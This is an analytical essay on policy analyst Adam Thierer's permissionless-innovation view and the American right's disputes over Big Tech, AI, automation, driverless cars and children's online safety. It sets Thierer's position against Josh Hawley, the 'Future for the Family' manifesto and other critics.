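# Adam Thierer on the American right's split over technology and AI

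## Who is Adam Thierer, and what divides the American right over technology?

Adam Thierer is an American policy analyst who has written about technology regulation for more than thirty years. He works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and has concentrated on artificial intelligence since 2022. He belongs to the part of the American right that wants government to leave technology companies largely alone. Most Republicans in Congress took roughly that view of big business for a generation. Since about 2019 a growing number of conservatives, most prominently Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, have abandoned that view, and Thierer has argued with them.

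Thierer has built his career in Washington's free-market policy institutions. He lists earlier posts as a fellow in economic policy at the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank; director of telecommunications studies at the libertarian Cato Institute; president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, which worked on digital policy; and senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. The list comes from a running catalogue of his AI writing that he began in July 2022 because he expected AI to become "the most important technological revolution of our lifetimes". By April 2025 it had well over a hundred entries, many of them testimony or letters against particular state bills. He criticises the left as well as the right. In September 2026 he and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders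 and Representative Greg Casar in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

### Permission and precaution

Most of what Thierer writes applies one idea, permissionless innovation, which he set out at book length in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), the expanded edition of a 2014 book. He argues that experimentation "should generally be permitted by default", without creators needing approval from public officials before they develop and release a new technology. Unless somebody can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm to society, it should go ahead, and people should deal with problems if and when they appear. The opposite is the precautionary principle, which he defines as government curtailing or forbidding an innovation until its developers prove that it will cause no harm, including harm to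 cultural norms and traditions.

Thierer's argument for the first default is that societies learn by trying things. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who pointed out that a society which may try nothing until it knows the outcome can try nothing at all, and so never finds out which new things would have made it safer. Forbidding something also deprives people of its benefits, and nobody sees the loss because the product never exists. People also adapt to new things by developing habits, norms and fixes that no regulator could have planned.

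His main example is the internet. Until the early 1990s the American government barred commercial use of the network, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending e-mail for profit over its predecessor, ARPAnet, was "both anti-social and illegal". The Clinton administration then opened it to business. In 1996 Congress added Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and in 1997 the White House declared that the private sector should lead. Companies went on to build search engines, online shops and social networks without having to ask for permission. Thierer's example of the opposite rule is 23andMe, which sold a $99 home genetic test. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration ordered the company to stop marketing the health information that came with the test, and later allowed the test back on sale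 with only limited results.

The comparison makes the principle look slightly better than it should, because the two cases differ in their stakes as well as in the rule that governed them. A bad website usually wastes an afternoon of its users' time, while a misread health risk can do much more harm.

Thierer writes that government precaution, acting before harm occurs, might make sense where the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. His examples are uranium and bazookas, which he thinks governments are right to restrict. He thinks regulators should have to justify restrictions through benefit-cost analysis. He also accepts that human cloning and genetic experimentation call for more prudence, because they touch on what it means to be human. He thinks families and firms may be as careful as they like, but he objects to imposing their caution on everyone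 by law.

Much then depends on what counts as harm, and the principle gives less guidance on this than it seems to. An essay on Technology Liberation Front (2017), a technology policy blog to which Thierer contributes, concedes that both principles are looser than their critics suppose and that there is no widely shared definition of "technological harm". Thierer's table lists "intangible (psychic)" harms among those that generally do not justify precaution. Much of what conservatives hold against social media falls into this category, including distraction, compulsion, loneliness, and the weakening of family and community life. Someone who thinks these are the gravest harms a technology can do would therefore lose the argument under this test before any evidence was considered.

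The idea has still been influential. The American Mind, a conservative magazine, described it as the prevailing framework for innovation policy on the libertarian right. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson draws on Thierer's book in *Law Proofing the Future*, which defends the common law against new technology statutes.

### Four factions

The 2016 book also contains an early sketch of the present quarrel, borrowed from Virginia Postrel. Her *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) divided people into "dynamists", who welcome open-ended change, and "stasists", who do not. Among the stasists, technocrats want to manage change according to a plan, and reactionaries want to hold on to an older way of life. Thierer noted that the technocrats tend to be progressives and the reactionaries social conservatives, and that both end up asking government to control innovation. At the time he mostly criticized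 regulators, and a Republican senator with a plan for redesigning social media would have been unusual.

Four groups matter in what followed. The free-market right consists of conservatives and libertarians, including Thierer, who want little regulation of business. National conservatives accept government action to protect nation, family and tradition, which they put before free markets. The populist right is the wing of Donald Trump's coalition that speaks for ordinary people against elites, among which it counts the largest technology companies, or Big Tech. The tech right, the newest group, consists of founders, investors and officials from the technology industry who joined Trump's coalition around the 2024 election.

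These labels describe tendencies, and many people fit more than one. Hawley has spoken at the National Conservatism Conference and is also the Senate's best-known populist on monopoly. The financier Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, belongs to the technology industry, yet Washington Examiner's *The new trustbusters* reported in 2021 that he had donated to Hawley and had given $10 million to a pair of super PACs, which are independent campaign funds, backing two Senate candidates who ran against concentrated corporate power. One was J.D. Vance, later Trump's vice president. Senator Mike Lee of Utah, one of the more libertarian Republicans, came to think that the companies' size might be a problem. Even the Heritage Foundation, Thierer's former employer, pledged in May 2021 to take no more money from Big Tech.

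The tech right is the hardest of the four to define. The newsletter jasmi.news, examining the label after the 2024 election, quoted one description of its outlook as "broadly pro-capitalist, enthusiastically pro-technology and unabashedly hierarchical". Another writer it quoted identified these newcomers with Postrel's dynamists, which ought to make them Thierer's natural allies. But that writer added that they favour free markets only as long as markets deliver the most progress, and would accept an enlightened authoritarian state if it delivered more, which Thierer would not. The newsletter also warned against including every founder in the category, because many who defended skilled immigration in the row over H-1B work visas were probably Democrats or independents.

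### From Hawley's first bills to the 2024 election

Hawley entered the Senate in early 2019, having already opened antitrust investigations of Google and Facebook as Missouri's attorney general. That May, he argued for going further in a speech at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. The religious magazine First Things printed the speech as *The Big Tech Threat*. Hawley said social media companies practise "attention arbitrage", meaning that they acquire their users' attention and immediately sell it to advertisers for the highest price. Such an opportunity ordinarily closes as people notice the gap, but he argued that this one stays open because the platforms are built to be addictive, so users do not decide rationally how to spend their time. He linked heavy use to rising depression and suicide among teenagers, while granting that the link might be "correlation,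 not causation". He also argued from opportunity cost, a concept Thierer uses against regulation, asking what else a generation of the country's best engineers might have made if they had not been building these products.

On June 19, 2019, Senator Hawley introduced the Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act. His office set out its terms in *Senator Hawley Introduces Legislation to Amend Section 230 Immunity for Big Tech* (2019). A large platform would lose the protection of Section 230 unless it proved to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), "by clear and convincing evidence", that its algorithms and its removal of content were politically neutral. It would have to pay for an audit, win the approval of a supermajority of commissioners, and apply again every two years. The bill covered companies with more than 30 million monthly users in the United States, 300 million worldwide or $500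 million in annual revenue. Hawley argued that Section 230 is a privilege no other industry enjoys, granted in exchange for an open forum that the companies had not provided.

Days later Senator Hawley's office announced a bill he had written with the Democrat Mark Warner on companies that harvest personal data. Hawley had also targeted "loot boxes", the paid mystery rewards in video games, and Lawfare, a law and security publication, saw the same worry about habit-forming design in his next proposal, the Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology (SMART) Act of July 30. According to his office, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces Legislation to Curb Social Media Addiction* (2019), the bill would ban infinite scrolling, autoplaying videos and reward badges that keep people coming back. It would also let federal agencies ban similar practices, and give users tools to track and limit their time.

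Two days later, Thierer replied on the Technology Liberation Front blog in *Sen. Hawley's Radical, Paternalistic Plan to Remake the Internet* (2019). He called the neutrality audit a "Mother, May I?" licensing scheme, which is accurate in his own terms because the company has to prove its innocence first, as the precautionary principle requires. He argued that the audit was a massive violation of the First Amendment and that it revived the Fairness Doctrine, an old rule requiring broadcasters to air contrasting views, which conservatives had spent years denouncing. He also asked whether anybody in Congress could really have steered the engineers to better work. He wrote that Hawley had become the "most aggressive Republican booster of Big Government" he had seen in thirty years.

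Some of these criticisms overstate what the bills would do. Thierer wrote that FTC officials would make speech decisions "for the entire Internet", though the thresholds excluded small and medium-sized companies. He also wrote of agency bureaucrats forcibly shutting people out of social media after thirty minutes a day. But he and his co-author Andrea O'Sullivan had summarized the limit as a default that users could raise in their settings and that reset every month. Hawley's office described only a tool for users and did not mention the default. The constitutional objection is stronger than these complaints because it holds however few companies the audit covers.

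Within a week The Federalist (2019), a conservative magazine, published a defence of Hawley against the charge of being unconservative. Classical liberalism, it argued, claims to be neutral among ways of life but rewards those built on personal autonomy and economic efficiency, and puts the rest at a disadvantage even where it tolerates them. On this view, a conservative need not be horrified by regulation and can judge each proposal by whether it is prudent. The article does not show, or claim to show, that any of Hawley's bills *was* prudent. It does explain why Thierer's appeals to conservative principle failed to persuade his opponents. He took limited government to be the principle, while they thought of it as a means that had lately been serving other people's ends.

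Support in the party grew in 2020. In late May Twitter began attaching fact-checks to Trump's posts, and he responded with an executive order against Section 230. Hawley's next bill, announced by his office in *Senator Hawley Announces Bill Empowering Americans to Sue Big Tech Companies* (2020), would have made Section 230 immunity depend on a promise to moderate in good faith. A company that broke the promise would have owed $5,000 or actual damages, whichever was higher. Four Republican senators, including Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton, signed on. Free-market critics still objected in language like Thierer's, as the title of Sperry (2020), *Senator Hawley's Unconstitutional, Unconservative Attack on the Internet*, shows. The same year, conservative writers began to debate whether government should steer technology as well as restrain it.

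After the riot at the Capitol on January 6, 2021, the major platforms shut out President Trump. Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, from their app stores, and Amazon withdrew its cloud hosting. The usual free-market advice that unhappy customers should build a competitor now seemed unconvincing to people who had watched one go offline within days. Matt Stoller, an anti-monopoly researcher who had written for the left but also had readers on the right, told the Washington Examiner that conservatives had realised they were dealing with "private governments", and that they were already suspicious of government.

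Hawley had objected to the certification of Pennsylvania's electoral votes, and after the riot Simon & Schuster cancelled his book, *The Tyranny of Big Tech*. The conservative house Regnery published it on May 4, 2021, and Mind Matters, in *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021), reported that it topped three of Amazon's category lists in its first week. Its central argument is more about self-government than censorship. In the preface, published separately as *The Book Corporate Monopolies Did Not Want You To Read* (2021), Hawley writes that early Americans distrusted monopoly because they thought a republic needed independent working people with a real share in ruling it, and that they understood liberty as having that share. He argues that about a century ago the corporate barons of the Gilded Age and their allies persuaded the country that concentration was inevitable, and reduced liberty to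 a private space in a country run by managers and experts. Hawley calls this settlement "corporate liberalism" and the technology companies its heirs, and says they owe their position to government help as much as to enterprise.

That last claim matters most for the dispute with Thierer, because if it is right, the free market did not produce Big Tech, and one can defend the market without defending the companies. Hawley's evidence, as the Claremont Review of Books summarised it, includes the years when Amazon avoided collecting many state sales taxes, its cheap postal rates, and above all Section 230. These advantages are real, but Section 230 is weak evidence of favouritism toward large companies, because it covered every small website too and Thierer counts it among the reasons newcomers could start.

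Reviewers on Hawley's own side had other doubts. The Claremont reviewer shared Hawley's alarm but thought Theodore Roosevelt, Hawley's model trust-buster, was a poor guide because Roosevelt came to prefer federal regulation of large corporations over breaking them up. American Compass, a populist-right think tank, noted that Hawley never precisely defines Big Tech, though in practice he means Facebook, Google, Twitter, Amazon and Apple.

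By then Hawley was proposing stronger remedies. He wanted to bar any company worth more than $100 billion from buying another, and to drop the consumer welfare standard, under which antitrust law applies only when business practices hurt consumers. Robert Bork Jr., whose father had championed that standard, objected that the merger ban would restrict Boeing and Procter & Gamble as well as Google, and that conservatives were letting in a Trojan horse for the left. Hawley answered that he wanted an economy run neither by government nor by "a handful of woke corporations". Twenty-one Republican senators voted that year to confirm Lina Khan, a progressive critic of Amazon, to the FTC. In a Pew poll that July, most Republicans agreed that government should stop major technology companies from growing beyond a certain size. By September 2022 the argument had spread to children's online safety,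 where Technology Liberation Front accused conservatives of betraying their first principles.

By 2024 the populists had reason to think they were winning the party, but they had not expected people from the technology industry to join them. That year Elon Musk campaigned for Trump, and the investor Marc Andreessen and others in the industry also came over. The populists now shared a coalition with people whose industry they had been denouncing for five years, some of whom received high-profile appointments. According to the jasmi.news survey, traditional conservatives doubted that the newcomers had any moral compass and suspected them of accepting social damage now for growth later. Their complaints were nearly identical to those of technology's critics on the left. In February 2025, a few weeks into Trump's second term, Thierer published an essay titled "Can Trump Hold the Tech Right and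 Populist Right Together?"

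## Should conservatives want government to steer technology?

Thierer answered the question in that title by saying that Trump could perhaps hold the tech right and the populist right together for a time, though they are not natural allies. In the essay, which R Street Institute also published, he expected them to quarrel over skilled immigration, automation, driverless cars, children's safety online and energy. He thought that two common enemies, the Democratic Party and China, might keep them together. Most of these quarrels stem from a disagreement of principle. Thierer wants government to let the people who make and buy technology decide its direction. His opponents on the right think that somebody always sets a direction, and that voters should have a say in it.

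### The case for free experiment

Thierer's argument starts from economic growth. The abstract of a lecture he gave in April 2026, LSE's *Defending technological dynamism and the freedom to innovate* (2026), calls innovation "the fundamental driver of economic growth and improvements in human well-being". On that view, when precaution prevents unseen benefits, it also reduces growth. In 2025 congressional testimony, Thierer said that European regulators treat innovators as "guilty until proven innocent" of some theoretical future crime. He thinks this hurts "little tech", meaning start-ups and small developers, the most because they struggle with compliance costs.

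In R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* (2025), based on a talk he gave that August, Thierer recalls that when he began working on technology policy, the United States and Europe were about level in talent and leading firms. Now 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American, as are seven of the eight companies worth over a trillion dollars. None of the eight is European. America has 75 percent of the total value of the world's "unicorns" (private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars), and Europe has 3 percent. Thierer attributes the difference to policy, saying that in the 1990s Washington made the freedom to innovate its default while Europe regulated from the top down.

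These figures show that America won, which hardly anyone disputes, but they are much weaker evidence of why it won. Pardue (2025), in *Innovation Policy as a Strategy for US Competitiveness*, describes a system, begun after the Second World War, in which businesses, universities and the federal government work together from basic research to commercial sale. He also credits the country's deep capital markets with bringing inventions to scale. Those advantages are older than the policies of the 1990s, and comparing America with Europe cannot separate their effect from that of light regulation. China also complicates the argument. Thierer says that it is overtaking Europe as America's main competitor, and that its government invests heavily in technology and builds censorship into it.

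Still, the web is a good example for Thierer's side. Tim Berners-Lee invented it at CERN, a publicly funded laboratory in Geneva, but most of the companies that grew rich from it were American, so public science was evidently not enough on its own. The light rules of the 1990s probably helped those companies a good deal, but Thierer's figures do not establish that they were the main reason for their success.

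He draws the same lesson for AI, which he says will be either "born free" or born in a regulatory cage. He still wants the law to apply to it. He counts 441 federal agencies, many of which already oversee AI in their own fields, and he would give them more staff and training if they needed it. He also wants Congress to pass a basic AI law and a privacy law. His position therefore does not quite fit the libertarian "do nothing" strategy that Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, attacks in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026).

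Thayer's point about timing is harder to answer. He argues that Washington waited too long to act on social media, and that the delay let a few companies entrench their power and left the country with harms it can barely reverse. If he is right, waiting for harms to appear before addressing them may mean acting too late. Thierer also fears entrenchment, but he expects regulation to cause it, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a start-up out of business.

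### The "Tech New Deal" and its critics

The demand that conservatives give technology a direction was already several years old. In December 2019 seven editors and officials from the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank in California, and from magazines including First Things signed The American Mind's manifesto *For Real American Greatness, A Tech New Deal*. They wrote that innovation, "even so-called 'permissionless' innovation, is not an end in itself" and must serve human ends. They wanted government to investigate firms that used technology to monopolise profits and speech, forbid collaboration with foreign enterprises rooted in hostile militaries, and train and fund officials who could understand gene editing and neural networks. They rejected "sheer Luddism" and thought technology companies' agenda was a bigger problem than their size.

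In The American Mind's *Don't Panic on Tech*, a free-market critic replied that federal agencies would run the program and conservatives do not staff them, so the Claremont Institute's New Deal would likely become one designed at Harvard's school of government. The critic added that the platforms had been good to conservatives such as Dennis Prager, whose videos were drawing a billion views a year, mostly from people under 35, whom the old broadcasters would never have let him reach. The manifesto's plan to train officials better would make them more competent, but it does not really answer the staffing objection because it would not make them more conservative.

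Zach Graves criticised both camps in The American Mind's *A New Tech Agenda Requires Expertise and Realism* (2020). He agreed with Thierer that technology had lifted Americans out of drudgery, and that it would be prudent not to sacrifice future gains while trying to prevent harm. He thought Thierer's caveats were in the right places, but complained that zealous followers ignore them and that Thierer's book gives relatively little space to harms and hard cases, though Thierer had explored them elsewhere. Graves wrote that libertarians were not thinking hard about remedies for technology's threats to family life or national security. Thierer's later list of agencies partly answers this objection by showing who would act on an unsafe medical device or a fraud. It is much less helpful on family life, which most of those agencies don't deal with.

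Graves also objected to Thierer's praise of Uber. Thierer had told an interviewer that the company was the biggest law-breaker in the world, and added "God bless them for it!" Graves wrote that this sounds to many traditional conservatives like contempt for the rule of law. He was glad that Uber existed, and he conceded that its tactics worked only because the public liked the service so much that local governments gave up protecting its competitors. That is a decent defence of Uber, but Thierer's praise still conflicts with his own alternative to prior approval, which is to enforce existing law afterwards. Thierer could answer that taxi licensing is itself a demand for permission and protects incumbents more than passengers. But somebody would then have to decide which laws deserve obedience, and conservatives do not usually leave that decision to the company involved.

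Graves also objected to the story in which a garage inventor waits for government to get out of the way, because it leaves out the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, whose money helped to create Silicon Valley. He thought many of today's libertarians would have opposed both the Apollo programme and DARPA, the military research agency that funded the internet's predecessor, had they been around when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The history is right, but it does not directly challenge permissionless innovation, because a government can pay for research without requiring anyone to ask before using the results, as Washington roughly did with the internet. The objection works better against the idea that government should not choose directions for technology, since the Pentagon plainly chose some.

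Graves's last charge was that right-leaning think tanks concentrate on privacy law, Section 230 and telecoms, subjects that large companies have budgets to fund. Even when the money doesn't change analysts' opinions, he argued, it directs their attention, and talented people end up fighting lobbying wars. Graves accused no institution by name, and Thierer was then at the Mercatus Center, so the charge is not evidence about R Street's funding. A sponsor's interest in an argument also doesn't make the argument false. But corporate funding could help explain why free-market analysts said so much about Section 230 and so little about harms.

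Graves criticized Hawley's side just as sharply. He said its members were "still swinging blindly looking for a piñata", that their criticisms tended to be culture-war propaganda or half-baked ideas borrowed from progressives, and that they should build expertise first. He argued that abolishing Section 230 would not cure political bias, that breaking up the largest companies would help China, and that most conservatives would hate an internet on which platforms had to follow the First Amendment. He preferred measures that make it easier to compete, such as letting users take their data to a rival service, making services work with one another, and loosening the computer-crime and intellectual-property laws that incumbents use against challengers.

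### "A Future for the Family"

Five years later some of them had done so. On January 29, 2025, nine days after Trump's second inauguration, First Things published *A Future for the Family*, a statement of principles by Toscano, Morell and colleagues (2025). Michael Toscano runs the Institute for Family Studies, a research group in Virginia. Clare Morell and Brad Littlejohn were fellows of the Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington, Jon Askonas taught politics at the Catholic University of America, and Emma Waters worked at the Heritage Foundation. More than two dozen others signed, including Heritage's president Kevin Roberts, the political theorist Patrick Deneen and several scholars from the American Enterprise Institute, long a home of free-market economics. The Institute for Family Studies announced the statement in *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025), which offered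 the tech right a partnership on the ground that the two groups had elected Trump together and now had to govern together.

"Technology is not neutral," Morell wrote in her newsletter, rejecting the view that a device only adds to what people can do and that its effects depend on how they choose to use it. Toscano had argued against that view more fully during the 2024 campaign in *The Myth of Technological Neutrality*, published in First Things. He thinks we should first ask what kind of people any technology makes us into, and that new technologies empower some groups over others. Littlejohn (2025), in *The family and technology*, points out that conservatives used to worry about what was on the screen but hardly about the screen itself, though the car had already disrupted communities and household appliances had changed the roles of men and women. Toscano and colleagues conclude that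 today's technologies serve the military, bureaucratic and corporate purposes for which people built them, and that the market has failed to produce technologies that help families.

Thierer could accept most of this and still deny that government should steer technology. Two of Toscano's own examples help his case, because they show people resisting changes the state had imposed. French drivers destroyed about 60 percent of the country's speed cameras after a new fuel tax and a lower speed limit, and Sri Lankans rioted over a ban on chemical fertilisers.

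The ten principles, in brief, are these:

1. Heal disease and ease dying, without pursuing radical life extension or hastening death.
2. Support women's natural ability to conceive and bear children, and do not bypass it.
3. Protect sexuality from violent pornography, deepfakes, AI sexual companions and the like.
4. Loosen the grip of smartphones and social media on childhood, and move screens from the centre of the classroom.
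5. Oppose products built on compulsive use, and keep smartphones optional for taking part in society.
6. Give citizens ownership of their data and choices about the algorithms behind their feeds.
7. Favour repairable devices and open-source software, and oppose universal mandates such as the one for electric vehicles.
8. Favour technologies that add to workers' skill over those that replace them.
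9. Revive the household economy by clearing away limits on home production and making work more flexible.
10. Launch projects such as crewed spaceflight, and end subsidies for artificial substitutes such as lab-grown meat.

A libertarian could accept parts of the last four. The fifth is central to the dispute because it means that a purchase doesn't show what is good for the buyer. Littlejohn helped to write a longer defence, The New Atlantis' *Stop Hacking Humans*, which opens with OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. The number of users and the number of creators each rose by 75 percent between March and April 2020, as lockdowns began. Littlejohn sees that growth as a business exploiting impulses that people would be better off controlling, while a crude market theorist would see it as demand meeting supply.

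The second principle relies on the same essay's distinction between healing, which restores a human function, and hacking, which satisfies a desire by bypassing that function. Painkillers are reasonable while a patient recovers, but taking oxycodone for life means giving up on recovery. In vitro fertilisation is a hack by this test, because it leaves the causes of infertility untreated and moves conception from the body to the laboratory. The test is less clear than it looks, because a pacemaker does not heal the heart either, and few people would call it degrading. Distinguishing the two cases requires a prior belief about which functions are essential to being human, and a couple who do not share that belief will see IVF simply as a way to have the child they want.

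The eighth principle is relatively mild on automation. It proposes to "balance the pace" by investing in new skills and job recovery in the worst-affected industries, though it does not specify who would set the pace. Thierer had warned in early February that populists would join unions in backing bills against automation, and that these bills would hurt the labour-saving products many on the tech right were building. He responded to the manifesto itself on February 17 in a Medium essay, "The Radicalism of the 'Future for the Family' Technology Manifesto".

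### What evidence could settle, and what it could not

A fair amount of this dispute is about facts. Historians and economists could in principle work out how much of America's lead came from light regulation. Experience should also show whether rules made late can still undo the harm, and whether agencies would use new powers as conservatives intended. Askonas and Toscano (2025), in *Technology for the American Family*, note that social conservatives reflexively blame culture and the economy for the breakdown of the family across the developed world. Whether technology deserves much of the blame is also an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because technology, culture and the economy all changed at once.

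The effect of phones on children is a similar question. *Stop Hacking Humans* cites a 2023 University of North Carolina study, which found that the brains of middle-school pupils who checked social media many times a day developed differently. The essay says these children become "hard-wired" for its rewards. That claim goes too far, because the children chose how often to check, and those who checked most may have differed from the start. Better studies could narrow this disagreement.

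Better evidence would not settle some of the other disagreements. If researchers proved that in vitro fertilisation harmed no mother and no child, the second principle would still stand, because the objection is to making children rather than begetting them. Studies would not settle the question of psychological harms for Thierer either, because his test for precaution generally leaves them out. The two sides disagree about whether an adult's choice settles what is good for that adult, and about whether law should protect a way of life. Thierer treats the burden of proof as the main issue. Where it should fall depends partly on how often new technologies do lasting damage and partly on which mistake a person would rather make.

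Corbin Barthold, a writer on technology policy, thinks the camps can live with such differences. In City Journal in autumn 2025, he proposed reviving "fusionism", the theory Frank Meyer used to justify the conservative alliance of the early 1960s. Meyer argued that American conservatism rests on both liberty and tradition, and that libertarians and traditionalists needed each other, above all against their common enemy, communism and collectivist liberalism. Barthold puts the tech right in the libertarians' place and the populist right in the traditionalists', with "woke progressivism" as the common enemy and China as a further reason to stay together. He wants the industry to accept that populists supply the votes, answer their fears and stay open to reasonable legal guardrails, and he wants populists to accept that growth is a conservative good because it lets families afford a house and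 a car. He welcomes several ideas close to the family manifesto's, including parental controls, open-source software and devices that owners can repair.

This is a sensible bargain over policy, and it could settle many of the factual disputes by trial and compromise. It is less convincing about values. Barthold dismisses "post-liberals" such as Deneen as not conservative at all, yet Deneen signed *A Future for the Family*, so the alliance would exclude some of the people it most needs to win over. It is also doubtful that the two sides share an enemy. According to The New Atlantis' *Look at what technologists do, not what they say*, when Katherine Boyle, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed an alliance of technology and the family against the state, the editor Ari Schulman reminded her that social conservatives had mostly regarded technology as the villain. The Foundation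 for American Innovation's *The Right Needs a Tech Philosophy* (2025) takes seriously a book by the English writer Paul Kingsnorth, who goes further and treats progressivism and enthusiasm for technology as the same ideology. Conservatives who agree with him would see Barthold's proposed allies as opponents.

Shortly before the essay went online, Barthold lamented a "moral disintegration on the Right" in *Tech Progress in Weimar America*, which he said he wrote because he did not want Republicans to turn against AI. By the summer of 2026, The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* had declared the partnership dead and attributed its collapse to rival ideas of what a human being is. Its writer recalls a meeting at which a prominent Silicon Valley investor promised that AI would release a flood of small businesses. When the writer followed the investor into the hallway to ask what kind, the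 investor described companies that would replace call centres with AI, but had no answer for the single mother who works in a call centre and needs a wage now.

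## Which conservative technology rules does Thierer oppose, and how are they defended?

Thierer had expected automation to strain this alliance from the start. In his February 2025 essay, first published in the online magazine Discourse, he listed automation with skilled immigration, autonomous vehicles and drones, child safety, and energy as likely causes of disputes. He saw signs of trouble in Trump's first week back in office. Technology executives attended the inauguration, and others came to the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion partnership to invest in AI, but days later Vice President Vance told a television interviewer that "big tech does have too much power".

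The fight over immigration had already begun in December 2024, when Trump named the venture capitalist Sriram Krishnan as a senior adviser on AI. The activist Laura Loomer and others on the far right attacked the appointment, and the argument about H-1B visas took on racial overtones. Elon Musk defended Krishnan, and Trump said that his businesses relied on workers with these visas.

Thierer correctly predicted a dispute over energy, but he thought it would be between technology investors who wanted nuclear, solar and other clean power for their data centres and populists who defended fossil fuels and resented electric-car mandates. Instead, the dispute was mostly about who pays. In Festus, Missouri, the council approved a $6 billion data centre in 2026, and voters then removed every incumbent up for re-election, as Hawley recounts in First Things' *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* (June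 2026). He had already sponsored the GRID Act with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would require data centres to have their own power source. After heavy Republican losses in the November midterms, he called for a national pause on data centres, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The left-wing Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed one in the House.

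Thierer expected China to unite the coalition better than opposition to the Democrats would, at least at first, because the Democrats were in disarray and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and powerful model. He was unsure how long or how well this would work, since populists strongly support export controls and the tech right has mixed feelings about them. He also suggested that attacks on Big Tech might help, because many Silicon Valley investors want policies that favour smaller tech companies. But he doubted that either camp wanted to revive the Biden administration's antitrust cases, and instead proposed investigating how Biden's officials had dealt with the large companies. That would have given the populists a common enemy without the new rules Hawley has kept asking for.

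### Jobs

In the essay, Thierer pointed to the Hollywood strikes of 2023 and the dockworkers' strike of 2024, in which unions said job security worried them more than pay. New York legislators had introduced more than 100 AI bills in 2024, several of which would limit automated systems or tax firms that automate. He expected right-wing populists to join these efforts, and called this "horseshoe theory", the idea that the two political extremes bend towards each other. He wrote that it was sometimes hard to tell Hawley from Elizabeth Warren, the progressive Democratic senator, and that the two had co-sponsored a bill to break up large technology firms.

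Hawley went further in September 2025, when he told the National Conservatism Conference that "most jobs should be reserved for humans", as reported in The Daily Signal's *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People*. In his prepared text, he applied this to driving, making contracts, advising on critical medical treatment and acting as a legal agent. He cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and asked whether "sweeping floors at a data center" would replace them.

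Hawley's best argument came in the 2026 First Things essay. He writes that Americans adapted to earlier machines partly by passing laws that limited the working day, ended child labour and created pensions. Those laws often followed decades of suffering, and he argues that this time Americans could act before the damage. He also rejects a universal basic income, because he thinks work gives people dignity and independence that a monthly cheque cannot. His point about laws is a fair reply to Thierer, who tends to describe adaptation as something people manage without the state. But reserving jobs for humans is a much stronger measure than the reforms Hawley uses to justify it, because the eight-hour day limited working hours without stopping mill owners from buying better looms.

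Some of Hawley's proposals are milder, such as a bill that would make companies disclose layoffs caused by AI. In the op-ed *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026), he grants that automation in some fields might open opportunities in others, and asks government to study the job market and help people adapt. But the First Things essay from the same month proposes giving workers rights over AI in their companies and barring AI from dispensing medication, counselling people or arguing in court.

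The evidence so far favours Thierer on the number of jobs. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) cites experts who thought that changed tasks might matter more than mass unemployment. Hallas's *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* (2026) reports that by October experts found the picture far better than forecast, even in industries thought sensitive to AI. Hawley quotes a warning from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that "we may be witnessing the early stages" of displacement, and the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI could affect about 40 percent of the world's jobs. That 40 percent includes jobs that AI makes easier. Still, a good national total is little help to people whose trades have disappeared, and the layoff reports Hawley wants would show how many of them there are.

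### Driverless cars

Thierer disagreed with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a leading conservative think tank in that state, over driverless cars. The foundation had warned that "unfettered deployment of the technology puts Texans in harm's way" and that the cars threatened drivers' autonomy. It wanted more rules before deployment and protection for Texans' right to drive their own vehicles. Thierer replied that the foundation made the cars sound like "agents of chaos", and that crash data already suggested they might be safer than human drivers. Republicans in Indiana and Kentucky had also floated limits on driverless vehicles, backed by the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union.

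The robotaxi company Waymo publishes data that support him, in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the gap is wide enough that its cars could still come out safer even if the data were off by a good deal.

The Texans can also cite Waymo's December 2025 software recall, which the company issued because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, some of them in Austin.

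A driverless car can be much safer than a human driver on ordinary trips and still fail in a situation most people would understand at once. A recall is close to what Thierer recommends, since it fixes a fault after it appears and leaves the rest of the service alone. The Texas foundation would rather find such faults before deployment. That is reasonable if testing is quick, but if Waymo's data are even roughly right, each month of delay means injuries that driverless cars would have prevented. The foundation's worry about personal autonomy is weaker, since letting a company run driverless taxis does not stop anyone else from driving.

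None of this addresses Hawley's objection, which is about livelihoods. In the 2025 speech he said self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers, and millions who drive taxis or for companies like Uber, out of work "near instantly". By June 2026 he had narrowed his demand, supporting every technological aid for commercial drivers and opposing only their replacement. If driverless trucks prove as safe as Waymo says its taxis are, a rule against replacing drivers would protect their jobs but lead to more injuries on the road. Waymo's record comes from robotaxis, so it cannot show whether driverless trucks will be that safe.

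### Children and chatbots

Events have undermined Thierer's language about children more than his policy. The tech right and the populists had worked together against what both saw as censorship on campuses and social media. But the populists also wanted online age checks and limits on what children could see, which they justified by "child safety", a rationale Thierer called amorphous. He predicted that AI-generated content would set off "more techno-panics". As an example of the populist mood, he cited a podcast on which two analysts from the Texas foundation said that "social media led to dead children".

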